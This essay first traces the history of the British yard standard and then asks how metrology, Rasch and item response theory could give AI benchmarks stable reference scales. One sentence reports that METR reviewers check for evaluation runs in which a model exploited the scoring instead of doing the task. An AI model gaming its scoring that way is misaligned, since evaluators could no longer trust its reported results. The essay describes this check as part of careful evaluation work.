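The best evidence of the lost yard's length was a scale that Baily had designed for the Astronomical Society in 1833, but it too seemed to have changed. It was made of three brass tubes drawn one inside another, and he had compared it with the legal yard shortly before the fire. In 1835 it was slightly longer than two similar scales. When he checked again in April 1844, it was shorter than both, having shifted against them by 0.0002 to 0.0003 inches. Baily and his colleagues stopped trusting it. While correcting proofs in 1858, Airy found that Baily had reversed all the signs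 in a related set of observations, and concluded that the scale had deserved more trust than the committee gave it. The apparent shift did not depend on that error, however, so the committee's caution still seems justified.

### Rebuilding the yard

Baily died in August 1844 and Sheepshanks took over, also without pay. He reported that the materials for the restoration were "generally unsound", and tried to remove every source of error he could think of. His microscopes stood on stone piers in a cellar of Somerset House, London. The bars floated in mercury beneath them, inside a tank of water that kept their temperature steady, and he usually left them overnight before taking a reading. He spent more than two years learning to make reliable thermometers, checking the bore of each tube by sliding a thread of mercury along it. Airy estimated that the project involved nearly 200,000 microscope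 readings.

In 1848 Sheepshanks estimated the length of a new bar, Brass 2, in inches of the lost yard. He measured Brass 2 against older scales that others had compared with the original, and relied on their results.

| Scale linking Brass 2 to the lost yard | Implied length of Brass 2 (inches) |
|---|---|
| Shuckburgh Evelyn's, from 10 to 46 inches | 36.000280 |
| Shuckburgh Evelyn's, from 0 to 36 inches | 36.000084 |
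| Kater's, made for the Royal Society | 36.000229 |
| Ordnance Survey iron bar 1A | 36.000303 |
| Ordnance Survey iron bar 2A | 36.000275 |
| Average | 36.000234 |

The highest and lowest values differ by 0.00022 inches. That is good compared with anything from 1743, but the new apparatus could measure much smaller differences. The error came mainly from the old comparisons.

Sheepshanks later found a better way to light the lines, so he discarded this work and started again, this time without Shuckburgh Evelyn's scale. He eventually chose a bar called Bronze 28 as the basis for all his comparisons and put its length at 35.999992 inches of the lost yard. That figure was less certain than it looks, because he had derived it from another bar, Bronze 12, and estimates of that bar's length still ranged over about 0.00024 inches. Airy acknowledged that the old yard's length was "truly indeterminate"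 because its dots were so large and irregular. This definitional uncertainty let the committee choose any length within a narrow range.

By then Sheepshanks had noticed that he and his assistant William Simms, junior, got different lengths for the same bars. In 1852 he brought in four other experienced observers. All six compared Bronze 10 with Bronze 28, and most of them measured other bars too. On Bronze 10, Sheepshanks and Simms differed by 0.0000198 inches. Judging by the scatter in each man's readings, their results should have been accurate to about 0.0000015 and 0.0000026 inches respectively. They also disagreed on whether Bronze 7 was longer or shorter than Bronze 28.

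Astronomers called this effect the personal equation. Each observer places the crosshair on a line slightly differently, and does so consistently. Simms's readings were the most consistent of the six, yet his result for Bronze 10 was the furthest from Sheepshanks's. More readings could not remove a fixed error, so the committee averaged the observers' results with equal weight, however many readings each had taken. A benchmark could have a similar problem if one laboratory ran it a hundred times with a single grader, because the average would still reflect that grader's habits.

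### Did Bronze 28 change?

In April 1855, with the work almost finished, Sheepshanks compared a steel bar with Bronze 28 in two ways. The steel bar came out 3.61 millionths of a yard shorter when he compared them through four iron bars of known length, but only 0.46 millionths shorter when he compared them directly. He concluded that Bronze 28 had shrunk by about 0.0001 inches, and considered discarding years of results.

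Bronze 28 had recently lost a covering of gold-beater's skin, a thin membrane that protected it from the mercury, and Sheepshanks wondered whether the covering had been holding it stretched. He measured four other bars with their coverings on and then off, and found no consistent effect. He and a young assistant then repeated his earlier comparisons of Bronze 28 with 27 bars. If Bronze 28 had shrunk permanently, all of them should now have seemed longer by about the same amount. Some seemed longer, but others seemed shorter, and the average change was less than half a millionth of a yard.

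Airy accepted that this showed the measurements were generally trustworthy, but he still thought that Bronze 28 had really shortened in early April and recovered by the end of the month. He could not suggest a cause, and a measurement error seems at least as likely. The direct comparison was made at about 45.5 °F, and because steel and bronze expand at different rates, the correction to 62 °F was about 20 times the discrepancy. An error of 5% in that correction would have been enough to produce the discrepancy, although Sheepshanks did not believe his error could be that large. The best evidence for Airy's view is that Bronze 12 also seemed longer than before when Sheepshanks measured it in late April. It was made of the same metal as Bronze 28, so the temperature should hardly have mattered. But Sheepshanks had stopped using Bronze 12 as his basis, partly because observers disagreed about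 where its lines were.

Sheepshanks had a stroke on 29 July 1855, the day before the Act that made his yard the legal standard received royal assent, and he died on 4 August.

### The Parliamentary Copies

The Act of 1855 made Bronze 19, renamed No. 1, the legal yard, and it went to the Exchequer. Bronze 28 stayed at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich for everyday comparisons, so that people would seldom need to handle the legal standard. Four other bars became Parliamentary Copies. The Royal Mint, the Royal Society and the Royal Observatory received one each, and workmen walled the fourth into the sill of a recess in the new Palace of Westminster. The Act repealed the pendulum clause and allowed the Treasury to restore a lost yard from any remaining copy.

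None of the copies was exactly a yard long at 62 °F, so the committee stamped each one with the temperature at which it would be. For example, the Greenwich copy was about 1.5 millionths too short, and bronze expands by about 9.5 millionths per degree, so its stamp read 62.16 °F. Unlike the Exchequer's old seals, each stamp gave the correction for its bar. The copy in the wall was the safest from handling, but nobody could check it without opening the wall.

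All these bars were made of the same bronze, and the legal standard and its four copies had been cast in the same year, 1845. If they had shrunk at the same rate, comparing them with one another would not have revealed the change. In 1847 the physicist Michael Faraday wrote to Airy that comparisons between standards of different metals might be very important later. Sheepshanks made bars of iron, steel and copper, but none of them became a Parliamentary Copy.

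### Later change and the yard of 1959

Britain sent dozens of bars to other governments and to its colonies. The United States received Bronze No. 11 and used it as its standard. *Weights and Measures Standards of the United States* (Judson, 1963) reports that American officials took the bar back to England in 1876 and 1888 and found that its length relative to the British yard had changed in ways that could not reasonably be due to changes in No. 11 alone. In 1893 they stopped trying to match the British bar and defined the American yard as 3600/3937 of a metre, based on the platinum-iridium metre kept near Paris.

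The British yard was getting shorter. *Slowly Changing*, a newspaper report of 1930, describes an official re-examination between 1922 and 1927, in which experts put the loss since 1852 at about 0.0002 inches. That is less than a three-hundredth of the gap between the Guildhall and Clockmakers' yards, and too small to notice when measuring cloth. It is also about as large as Sheepshanks's uncertainty about the old yard's length, judging by the spread in his five estimates of Brass 2.

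The American and British yards eventually differed by up to about 0.00013 inches, a difference that engineers noticed and that mattered to people who made and calibrated gauge blocks. The national laboratories of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to use a yard of exactly 0.9144 metres for scientific and technical work from 1 July 1959. This shortened the American yard by 2 parts in a million and lengthened the British one by slightly less.

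In October 1960 an international conference redefined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of orange-red light from krypton-86. Through the metre, the yard now depended on a natural constant, as Parliament had intended in 1824, and laboratories could measure this one far better than Kater could measure a pendulum.

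## What could take the place of the yard bar in AI evaluation?

A yard bar served as a standard because it changed very little, instrument-makers could copy it closely, it suited the lengths people measured, and it had the property they were measuring, which was length. AI evaluators could use a fixed set of test items, a reference model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) nobody alters, a fixed testing procedure, or the performance of skilled people. None of these matches the bar on all four counts.

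| Candidate | Does it stay the same? | Can people copy it exactly? | Does it cover the range? | Is it tied to the quantity of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed items | The text does, but the difficulty may not | Yes | Only until models answer nearly all of them | Only if success depends on the capability in question |
| Reference model | The weights do, but the software around them may not | Yes, if the weights are public | One model marks one point | It is an example of the capability, not a definition |
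| Fixed procedure | Only if every part is fixed, including the grader | Mostly | Perhaps, but one procedure may not suit every model | By convention |
| Human performance | Roughly, though people and their tools change | No | Up to the longest tasks that evaluators can pay people to attempt | Closely, for some kinds of work |

### Fixed items

A file is much easier to copy exactly than a bar. Even the Parliamentary Copies of the yard were slightly the wrong length. Two laboratories can compare their copies of a benchmark by each computing a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents. If the codes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

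An exact copy of a benchmark's items preserves their wording and answer key, but not necessarily their difficulty, which is the property that would make them a standard. A bar's length stays the same whatever people hold against it, but an item's difficulty depends on which models answer it. A question about events in 2025 is hard for a model whose training data end in 2024 and may be easy for a later one. Even the hardest question can be easy for a model whose training data included the answer.

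A fixed set of items also covers a limited range, so it can no longer separate new models once they get almost everything right. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue that static benchmarks inevitably reach this point, and call for dynamic tests that predict how a system will perform in use. Such tests could stay informative for longer, but they would lack the unchanging text that is the main thing a fixed set has in common with the yard bar.

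### Reference models

A reference model is more like a gauge block than a ruler, because it has a known value and evaluators measure it to check the measuring process. If its weights are public, anyone can keep an exact copy, although its responses may still vary with the software and hardware that run it. If a company offers the model only through its own servers, the company can withdraw it or change it, and outsiders may not be able to detect a change.

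*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that already grades systems against a reference of this kind. The reference combines the two best-scoring systems that are relatively open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters (weights). For each hazard, and overall, the reference score is the worse of the two systems' scores. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn a grade of "Good" or better.

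MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard for everyone. That may be good for safety, but it is odd for a measuring standard to change in this way. Suppose the reference gives unsafe responses to 1% of prompts and another system does so for 2%, a ratio of 2. If a later reference gives unsafe responses to only 0.5%, the ratio doubles to 4, although the other system has not changed. Users could still compare grades from different years if MLCommons kept each old reference and recorded how it scored against the new one.

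Grading against a reference can also cancel some errors. The largest source of error that MLCommons observed was the automatic evaluator, which sometimes misclassifies responses. *AILuminate* argues that the effect on grades is much smaller because the same evaluator marks the reference systems, so its bias affects their scores too. Similarly, a steel ruler can be compared with steel blocks in a warm room because both expand by about the same amount.

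One reference model may not be enough, however. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) presents a family of openly released models for comparing training methods and datasets. They come in four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and were trained with one documented procedure on nine main datasets. When the researchers used them to judge another dataset, its rank changed substantially with model size, so a comparison at a single size could have favoured the wrong dataset. Using reference models of several sizes avoids this problem within the range they cover, but these are far too small to mark the upper end of a scale for today's leading systems.

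### A fixed procedure

An evaluator could instead fix the whole evaluation setup and the number of attempts, and take whatever score a model gets under that procedure as the result. But a procedure can suit one model better than another. If a model performs badly because it handles a particular tool poorly, its score partly reflects the tool.

The evaluation organisation METR adapts its procedure for this reason. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, choose a suitable scaffold, and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and change the scores where necessary.

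METR's steps probably give a better estimate of what each model can do, but two models may be tested with different software. A fixed procedure measures performance under one setup, whereas METR's approach is closer to measuring the best performance its staff can obtain. These are different quantities, so a reference standard for one would not necessarily work for the other.

### Human time as a unit

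METR expresses its results in human time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR then fits a curve that relates an AI agent's chance of success on a task to the human time for that task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

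This unit is attractive because an hour means something to people who have never seen the test, and clocks are traceable to the SI second. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of people and tasks, and almost none from the clock. METR's experts average about five years of relevant experience but have little or no background on each task, so METR thinks its times probably overstate what a professional would need in an ordinary job. Leaving out failed attempts could make the times too short on hard tasks, because only the people who finished are counted. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

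The time a task takes people is also only loosely related to how difficult it is for a model. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

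Extending the range to longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Timing one expert on a task of that length takes two working days, and a useful average needs several experts. Evaluators would also have to specify which AI tools the experts could use, since otherwise the completion times would fall as the tools improved.

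### Is capability a quantity?

To judge whether a reference is tied to the quantity of interest, we have to assume that the quantity exists. It is easy to show that length is a quantity, because two five-yard pieces of cloth laid end to end make ten yards. *Educational assessment without numbers* describes the traditional definition of measurement, in which a measurement is the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same kind. It is much less clear what would make one model's reasoning ability twice another's.

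*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of mercury in a thermometer is a score, and we can treat it as a measurement of temperature because we know how heat expands mercury. We usually have no such theory relating a benchmark percentage to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch offered one criterion. In *On Specific Objectivity*, he says that he introduced the idea in the early 1960s and added "specific" because "objectivity" already had so many meanings. A comparison between two test-takers should not depend on which items they happened to answer, and a comparison between two items should not depend on who answered them. His statistical model meets this condition. If a test-taker has ability θ and an item has difficulty β, both in logits, the chance of a correct answer is:

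P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

The odds of success, P/(1 − P), are then e^(θ − β). Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0. They succeed 88% and 73% of the time on an item of difficulty −1, and 12% and 5% of the time on an item of difficulty 3. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7, but A's odds are e, or about 2.72, times B's on both items. The difficulty cancels out, much as the gap between the Guildhall and Clockmakers' yards stayed the same whichever rod the Royal Society chose as its reference.

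Real items often break this rule because success rises more steeply with ability on some than on others. If one item is twice as steep as the Rasch model assumes, A's odds on it are e², or 7.39, times B's. Rasch's followers would remove such an item, arguing that it does not measure the same thing in the same way. Other specialists in item response theory would keep it and add a parameter for steepness. Removing such items makes comparisons cleaner but may narrow the test. Adding the parameter describes more of the data, but comparisons then depend on which items are used.

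A good statistical fit would not show what the items measure. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results, so correlation is not enough. If larger AI models do better at both spelling and reasoning, a spelling test might rank models in the same order as a reasoning test without measuring reasoning.

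The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic objection. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that psychologists assumed abilities are quantities, never seriously tested that assumption, and failed to notice the omission. In an earlier paper, *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguished the task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from that of building procedures to estimate its size. In his view, psychologists skipped the first task.

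His objection turns on the difference between order and quantity. Imagine three AI models that attempt three items many times, with these invented success rates:

| | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | 20% |

A beats B and B beats C on every item, so their order is consistent. Yet no set of abilities and difficulties could produce this table if they combine like lengths and the difference between them determines success. A does better on the medium item than B does on the easy one, so A's lead over B would have to be larger than the step from easy to medium. B does better on the hard item than C does on the medium one, so B's lead over C would have to be larger than the step from medium to hard. A's lead over C would then be larger than both steps together, and A would do better on the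 hard item than C does on the easy one. But A gets 50% on the hard item and C gets 60% on the easy one.

This test is called double cancellation, and it is one of a longer series of such conditions. Failing them would be evidence that an attribute is not a quantity, though passing a few would not prove that it is one. Michell also wanted a theory of what makes one item require, say, exactly twice the ability of another, and he said psychologists had none.

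Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They noted that researchers routinely test item response models against data and often reject them. These tests cannot separate the assumption that an attribute is quantitative from the model's other assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, but scientists rarely test any hypothesis alone. They also noted that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of the additive structure that Michell wanted to test. Michell replied, in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, that he was accusing psychometricians rather than their models.

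Michell's best argument is that test designers often discard items that don't fit their model, and with enough effort they can find a set that fits almost any model. A benchmark built by removing every item that violated the Rasch model would therefore be poor evidence that capability is a quantity, even if its scale is convenient.

Evaluators can estimate a model's success rate on an item directly by giving it the item a thousand times from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person, who would remember the question. But many of those rates may be 0% or 100%, as they were for much of METR's GPT-5 example, and evaluators can learn little about distances from such rates. Michell describes a related paradox. If all chance disappeared from a test that otherwise fitted the Rasch model perfectly, each test-taker would get every item below a certain difficulty right and every harder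 one wrong. The results would show only the order, so the apparent distances depend on error.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether capability has a single dimension. It analysed results from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a single factor did, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some items remained correlated after the analysis allowed for these factors, and larger models could do better on one benchmark but worse on another. One number therefore captures something real about these models but leaves a good deal out. The analysis does not settle Michell's question, because factor analysis treats the underlying factors as quantities.

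If one model is better at mathematics and another at writing, there may be no fact about which is more capable overall. Perrier (2025) accepts in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale of capability might therefore not exist. He classes leaderboard ranks as ordinal, but energy use and training time as ratio measurements, for which "twice as much" makes sense. A buyer choosing between two models for one job may need only their order, while someone plotting the speed of progress needs the distances between scores to be meaningful.

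### Standards fixed by convention

The Mohs scale is not the only one that metrologists accept without a quantity like length behind it. Another of JCGM's examples is Rockwell C hardness, which a conventional procedure defines. A machine presses a diamond cone into a metal with a small force, increases the force, reduces it again, and records how much deeper the cone has gone. If that extra depth is h millimetres, then:

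hardness = 100 − h / 0.002

A depth of 0.08 mm gives a Rockwell hardness of 60, and 0.14 mm gives 30. The first metal is harder, but these numbers don't mean it is twice as hard, and a different cone or force would define a different scale. Rockwell values are still useful because laboratories agree on the procedure, check their machines with certified blocks, and know from experience how hardness relates to properties such as wear.

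Biological standards often depend on a particular batch of material. One of JCGM's examples is a World Health Organization standard for chorionic gonadotrophin, a pregnancy hormone, with 650 International Units in each ampoule. The unit is set by agreement about the contents of the ampoules. When a batch runs low, laboratories compare its replacement with the old material and assign the new batch a value, so that the unit continues.

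Evaluators could adopt a benchmark in the same spirit. They would agree that a score means performance on a named set of items under a named procedure, and they would compare each edition with its replacement before retiring it. They would not have to prove first that reasoning is a quantity. But the score would have a stable meaning only within that procedure, and people would need separate evidence that it predicted anything they cared about.

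### Commutability

Clinical chemists have found that a stable, carefully certified material can still be a bad reference. Blood serum processed to last for years may react differently from fresh serum in some tests. They call a material commutable if the results of two measuring procedures are related in the same way for that material as for ordinary samples.

Suppose two machines measure the same hormone. On patients' samples, machine 1 reads 100 and machine 2 reads 110. On a reference material with an agreed value of 100, machine 1 reads 100 but machine 2 reads 90, because processing has affected the material's chemistry. The laboratory corrects machine 2 by multiplying its readings by 100/90. Patients' results of 110 then become about 122, so the calibration has increased the disagreement between the machines from 10% to 22%, even though the reference had the right value and did not change.

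Reference items would be commutable if models compared with one another on them as they do on the ordinary tasks the items represent. In Rasch's terms, the odds ratio between two models should be about the same on both. Old multiple-choice puzzles might fail this condition if some developers had trained their models heavily on similar puzzles. Evaluators could check by giving both sets of tasks to a wide range of models and looking for any whose relative performance differed between the two sets. They would have to repeat the check as new kinds of model appeared, because the items might not be commutable for those models.

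A reference model has to be commutable too. An old model that cannot use tools might score 40% whether or not the evaluation setup provides them, while newer models gain 15 points with tools. An evaluator who compared the two setups using only the old model would conclude that they were equivalent, and might then mistake the 15 points for an improvement in the newer models.

In *AILuminate*, the evaluator's bias cancels out only if the evaluator misjudges the reference systems' responses about as often as those of the system being graded. The reference systems are small, and a much larger system's responses might be harder to classify.

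### Proposals to apply metrology to AI

Most proposals for applying metrology to AI start with uncertainty. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) argues that evaluators should treat benchmark datasets as instruments and report their precision and resolution, so that readers can tell whether a difference between two systems is large enough for the dataset to detect. It illustrates this with a word-similarity benchmark. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), from Britain's national metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory, also emphasises the uncertainty of AI outputs and examines how to certify AI systems as trustworthy.

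Perrier's broader proposal divides an AI system into layers, from its chips to its behaviour among people. Measurements of hardware, such as power use, could be traceable to SI units, while measurements of behaviour would rely more on psychometrics. Anyone making a measurement claim would have to state what they were measuring, the numerical scale, the rule connecting the two, and which changes of scale preserve the meaning. This would expose many vague claims, but it would not by itself supply a reference standard for behaviour.

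Explicit calls for traceability have so far focused on other parts of the problem. EURAMET (2025), the association of European metrology institutes, invited research on the traceable measurement of uncertainty in AI outputs, with at least three high-risk or metrological applications. Its examples include calculating radiotherapy doses. A radiation dose has a unit and physical standards, so researchers can check an AI system's answer against something outside the test.

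*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* also suggests looking outside the test, by converting safety scores into estimates of people's exposure to harm when a system is in use. It warns that scores not calibrated against outcomes in the field fail to track real harm. The reference would then be a record of what happened after deployment. That is closer to what a regulator wants to know than any set of test items, but the record would be incomplete and would arrive only after people had begun using the system.

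## How do shared questions or shared models put different tests on one scale?

An examiner can compare pupils who sat different exams if the exams had some questions in common, or if some pupils sat both. Evaluators can likewise link AI benchmarks through shared questions or through models tested on both. Both methods usually rely on item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that includes Rasch's formula.

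### From odds to a scale

Suppose that an AI model has strength A, an item has resistance D, and the odds of success are A/D. A model with twice the strength then has twice the odds on every item. Taking natural logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln(odds) = ln A − ln D = θ − δ

Here θ is the ability and δ the difficulty, both in logits. The chance of success then follows Rasch's formula, which has a shorter form:

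P = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x), an S-shaped curve. Psychometricians call the model the one-parameter model because each item has one parameter, its difficulty.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, but a table of right and wrong answers contains information about both. Take two items and count only the AI models that solved exactly one of them. For any model, the chance of solving only item 1, divided by the chance of solving only item 2, is:

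e^(θ − δ₁) / e^(θ − δ₂) = e^(δ₂ − δ₁)

Each model's ability cancels out, so the models don't have to be equally good. If 60 models solved item 1 but not item 2, and 20 did the reverse, then item 2 is harder by about ln(60/20), or 1.1 logits. In practice, software usually estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the whole table.

With a slope a for the steepness of each item, the formula becomes:

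P = σ(a(θ − δ))

A third parameter can allow for guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − δ)), where c is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right. For a multiple-choice item with four options, c might be about 0.25.

Models of real benchmark data often need a separate slope for each item. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The slopes varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. Guessing and other extra parameters added little.

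But slopes make scores harder to explain. Under the one-parameter model, two AI models that answer the same items and get the same number right have the same estimated ability. With slopes, the one that solved the steeper items gets a higher estimate. When Li and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy, 23% to 31% of them moved more than ten places. Ten places is a small move among 3,000 models, but it could matter to a developer near the top.

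### The origin and the unit

If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, each difference θ − δ stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. If the formula includes slopes, we can also stretch the scale without changing the predictions. For a model of ability 2 and an item of difficulty 1 and slope 1, the slope times the difference is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. If we double the ability and difficulty and halve the slope, we get 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1. Both versions fit any test data equally well, so somebody has to choose the origin and the unit, as the inventors of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales did. The one-parameter model fixes the unit by setting every slope to 1.

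*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the research group Epoch AI, sets both the zero point and the unit of its scale with a single benchmark. It gives WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 would therefore score 50% on WinoGrande, about the same as guessing, because each question has two options.

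Another convention sets the scale using the AI models themselves. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) standardizes the abilities of the models in its collection, so adding a group of stronger models could change every existing model's ability score. New data can also shift a scale fixed to WinoGrande, but its zero keeps the same definition.

### Linking through shared items

Suppose that evaluators fit the one-parameter model separately to test A and test B, which different AI models took. Each scale has its own zero, so an ability of 1.1 on B could be better or worse than 1.1 on A. Three anchor items appear in both tests, with these invented difficulties:

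| Anchor item | Difficulty on A | Difficulty on B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The questions are identical, so the evaluators attribute the average difference of 0.7 logits to the two zeros and add it to every ability on B. A model at 1.1 on B stands at 1.8 on A. Its chance of solving an item of difficulty 1.0 from test A, which it has never attempted, is:

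σ(1.8 − 1.0) = σ(0.8) ≈ 69%

Without the link, an evaluator might have compared 1.1 directly with 1.0 and predicted about 52%.

The anchors also give a rough estimate of the link's uncertainty. The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, so their average has a standard uncertainty of about 0.1/√3, or 0.06 logits. If the model's ability on test B was uncertain by 0.2 logits, the combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.21 logits, or between four and five percentage points in the prediction. As with the workshop ruler, the link adds very little to the total, so giving the model more items on test B would reduce the uncertainty more than adding anchors would.

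One bad anchor can cause a larger error than this calculation allows for. If the models that took test B had seen the third question in training, its difficulty on B might fall from 0.4 to −1.1. The average difference would then be 1.2 instead of 0.7, and every model that took B would be placed half a logit too high. The third difference would stand out at 2.2, so an evaluator who checked each anchor would probably catch the problem.

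Items that favour one family of models are harder to notice when there are many of them. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items on which Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi models did better than their general performance would predict. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang built shorter versions of five benchmarks from the items that showed the least of this effect, and compared them with random subsets of the same length and a similar mix of topics and difficulty.

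The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point swapped places. The random subsets typically reversed 11% to 25% of these pairs. On WinoGrande, both kinds of subset reversed about a third. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so these results are poor evidence that benchmark designers favour anyone. They do suggest that a lead of less than one point often depends on which items the test includes.

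The worst case for linking is a set of anchors that share the same bias. Suppose the anchors are 0.3 logits easier for Qwen models than for other models of equal ability, and that most of the models that took test A were Qwen models, while most of those that took test B were not. The anchors would look too easy on A, the estimated shift would be 0.4 instead of 0.7, and the ability estimates for the models that took B would be 0.3 logits too low. The three differences might still agree closely, because all three would be wrong by the same amount.

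### Linking through shared models

If two tests have no questions in common, evaluators can link their scales using AI models that took both. A pupil might tire or remember the first test, but a frozen model does not change between tests. If the tests measure the same thing, evaluators can therefore attribute a consistent difference between a model's two ability estimates to the scales.

When the statistical model includes slopes, the units may differ as well as the zeros. One remedy is to match both the average and the standard deviation of the shared models. Say that they average 0.5 on test A with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 0.1 on test B with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then:

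ability on A = 0.5 + (1.0 / 0.8) × (ability on B − 0.1)

A model at 0.9 on B stands at 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.5 on A.

Li and colleagues used this method because fitting thousands of items at once would have taken too much computing. They split the items into blocks of at least 100, fitted each block separately, and aligned the results through more than 3,000 models that had answered every item. The fit was acceptable or good on all five benchmarks. Conditions were favourable because the team estimated ability separately for each benchmark, and blocks of similar questions probably call for similar skills. Linking a coding test to a vision test through shared models is riskier because the two tests may call for different skills.

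### Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone

Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

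A table with so many gaps can put the benchmarks on one scale only if chains of shared models connect them all. If one group of models had scores only on the old benchmarks and another group only on the new ones, shifting the second group up or down the scale would not make the fit worse. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The common scale makes it possible to compare models whose abilities are too far apart for any single benchmark. An old model would score almost nothing on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a recent one would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. On the common scale, GPT-4 of March 2023 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

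These units mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues related them to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, roughly 45 minutes more than METR's own estimate. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Capability rises by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

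Several checks support the general trend. The estimates changed very little when Ho and colleagues used other benchmarks to set the origin and unit. When they dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported results on than on those they had not, but random splits often produced differences as large. The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is less certain. Nearly all models score close to zero on them, so Ho and colleagues think their formula probably overestimates it.

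They also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores against the curve's 86.4%, but the two shapes imply different distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve makes the step from 95% to 99% about ten times as long as the step from 50% to 54%, whereas the straight line makes them equal. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that IRT turns an ordering into a scale with a real unit. But that unit depends on which shape is assumed, and the fits here give little basis for choosing between them.

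The stretching is greatest near a perfect score. According to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a benchmark called Anthropic Red Team, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. IRT can separate models that look almost identical on a percentage scale, but the separation may depend on a few answers. With items of equal difficulty and a slope of 1, a model that fails one item in 1,000 is 0.69 logits above a model that fails two, the same gap as between models that score 67% and 50%.

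Another drawback of using averages instead of items is that a benchmark's questions would count twice if someone split it into two halves and listed them separately. Lin and Lin tested this kind of effect on 148 benchmarks, using results that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. Listing some benchmarks several times moved each configuration by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weighting, and by 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions were given less weight.

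Analysing individual items would avoid the problem of arbitrary splits, but item-level results are often unavailable. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs such data. Epoch AI now applies the Rosetta Stone method to continually updated results in its Epoch Capabilities Index, with a different origin and unit.

### Models that don't fit on one line

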